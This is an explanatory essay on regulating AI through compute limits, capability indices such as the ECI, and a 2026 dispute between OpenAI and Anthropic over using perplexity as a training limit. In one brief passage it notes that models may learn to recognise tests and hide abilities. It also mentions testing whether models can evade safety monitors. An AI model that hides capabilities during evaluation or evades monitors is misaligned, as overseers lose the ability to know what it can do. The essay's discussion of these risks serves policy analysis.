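The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model that passes hard tests gets a high score even if nobody has run it on the easy ones. An agency could define required compute as the least compute any system needs to reach, say, 150 points.

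One leaked test would distort such an index less than it would distort a small set of reference tasks. But the score is imprecise. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has risen by 14 points per year since reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so that interval covers about six months of progress at the frontier.

A general score is also a poor measure of any particular hazard. A model trained mainly to find security flaws might be dangerous at 140 points, even if a good general assistant would be harmless at 150. Benchmarks differ enormously in how much compute each question takes, so an average across them would not show how much compute a long cyberattack needs.

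*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 points on the ECI. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so if scores rise by 14 points per year, the commitment would take effect in about two and a half years. The proposal assumes that every five points doubles the danger, which would make a 205-point model about 150 times as dangerous as Astra. The post calls this assumption inaccurate, and Zhu's audit shows that such claims are fragile because they depend on the distances between scores as well as their order.

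The agency could also keep the limit fixed and convert each system's compute into that of a *reference model*, which it would store unchanged. If the reference model needs 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for work that a new system does with 10¹⁶, every operation by the new system counts as nine. With a limit of 10¹⁷ reference FLOP, the new system could use about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ actual FLOP, while an older, less efficient system could still use the full 10¹⁷. This avoids penalising people who use inefficient systems, but the agency would have to measure a conversion factor for every system.

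The factor may also change with the size of the task. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this problem for training, using an invented example in which a new model design cuts compute by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and a factor of 4 in a large one. If savings on inference behave similarly, a factor measured on short problems could be several times too low for a long agent run. On the hardest tasks the factor may be undefined, because the reference model fails however much compute it uses.

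A limit could instead depend on *rank*, for example by applying to the 1% of tasks that use the most compute each month. It would never require a new capability test, and Zhu's audit suggests that flawed benchmarks distort rankings less than they distort other measures. But a limit based on rank doesn't track a fixed hazard. If heavy use triples each year while the compute needed for a hazardous task falls threefold, then after two years the limit is nine times higher and the task needs a ninth of the compute. Rank is useful for directing attention to whichever systems are leading or whichever users are heaviest at the time, but it is unsuitable for catching a particular dangerous capability once that capability needs little compute.

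### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026, the two leading American AI companies argued publicly about which index to use for limits on training. In pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict text. *Pretraining loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Better predictions lower both.

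Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity (loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70.

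Critics quickly pointed out that the companies' numbers were not comparable. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Only the second is in the range Pachocki singled out. OpenAI employees replied that developers could easily adjust for this, for example by measuring loss per character.

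Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his own company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to using it as the basis for a limit. It doesn't include the effects of reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

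| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Three generations of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140. But these scores have a weakness as evidence in a public dispute. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't easily check it or compare it with the public index.

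*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Kaplan's concerns about how companies would respond to a limit on loss. Companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which makes models harder to align, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their release dates and to the perplexity of the models they started from, after adjusting for tokens. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points per year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models. A perplexity limit could therefore slow progress by at most about half (the interval for the remaining pace is 35% to 75% of the original). Ivanov warns that the result may not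 apply to closed models, or when companies are working around a limit.

Companies could also make perplexity look worse on purpose. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and still be very capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives but agrees that a developer could manipulate it.

Perplexity would be a particularly bad measure to tie a per-task limit to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. In that time developers taught models to reason and then cut the number of tokens the models needed on FrontierMath, but a limit tied to the chart would hardly have moved.

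According to Faisal, Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover much of what perplexity leaves out, but they would be harder to verify, and the companies would have more to argue about.

### Whether to keep a compute limit at all

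To tie a compute limit to a measure of capability, an agency has to find out which systems can do the hazardous task. It could then attach duties to those systems directly and ignore how much compute each customer uses.

A *capability trigger* of this kind would restrict harmless work less. In the quarterly example, one efficient model lowered the limit to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for everyone, including people using systems that can't do the hazardous task with any amount of compute. The problem gets worse with several hazards, because a single limit has to stay below the compute needed for whichever hazardous task needs the least. A capability trigger would affect only the systems that passed one of the tests, and efficiency gains would not weaken it.

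Recent disclosures about training strengthen the case against relying on compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that total includes reinforcement learning, although a reply to the post notes that the company's most powerful models may have used more. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that McCandlish thinks a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models and that regulators should also consider what a model can do. He still supported a compute threshold, at the 10²⁵ FLOP that Anthropic proposed in June.

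The best argument for keeping a per-task limit is that it is a cheap first filter. Suppose a provider handles 10 million tasks a day and an automated safety review costs one cent per task. Reviewing every task costs $100,000 a day, but if only 2% exceed the limit, reviewing just those costs $2,000. The saving shrinks as ordinary tasks use more compute, and if half of all tasks exceed the limit, the reviews cost $50,000 a day. If efficiency gains bring the hazardous task under the limit, the filter still saves money but no longer catches that task.

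A provider that records compute can also see, before a task finishes, that somebody is using a system unusually heavily. A capability test shows only what the system can do. Test results may also become less reliable. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises one could hide an ability. It would be much harder for the model to hide its compute use from the company that runs the chips.

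Some researchers prefer compute rules even for slowing AI development as a whole. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they divide their compute between research, customers and other uses, have independent auditors check the figures, and then limit the share that goes to research on more capable AI. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, and they say this would probably not be enough. Such a cap needs no capability score, but better algorithms would still let researchers achieve more with the same 15%.

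A regulator could also combine the two approaches by giving each system its own limit, equal to the largest budget at which it has failed the hazardous tests. If a system can't do the hazardous task with 10¹⁷ FLOP, customers could use up to that amount freely, and the provider would have to test further before allowing more. A more efficient successor that does the task with 10¹⁶ FLOP would fall under the duties once its own tests showed this, so one system's efficiency would not change another's limit. This resembles the proposals for declared reasoning budgets, but it would count all the compute in a task instead of the tokens in one call.

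The main weakness of this approach is that a system can become more efficient after it is tested, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when OpenAI changed the software around it. A provider would have to repeat the tests for hazardous capabilities after every such change, or test with a compute budget several times larger than it allows. Users of an open-weight model can make these changes on their own hardware, with no provider to repeat the tests.
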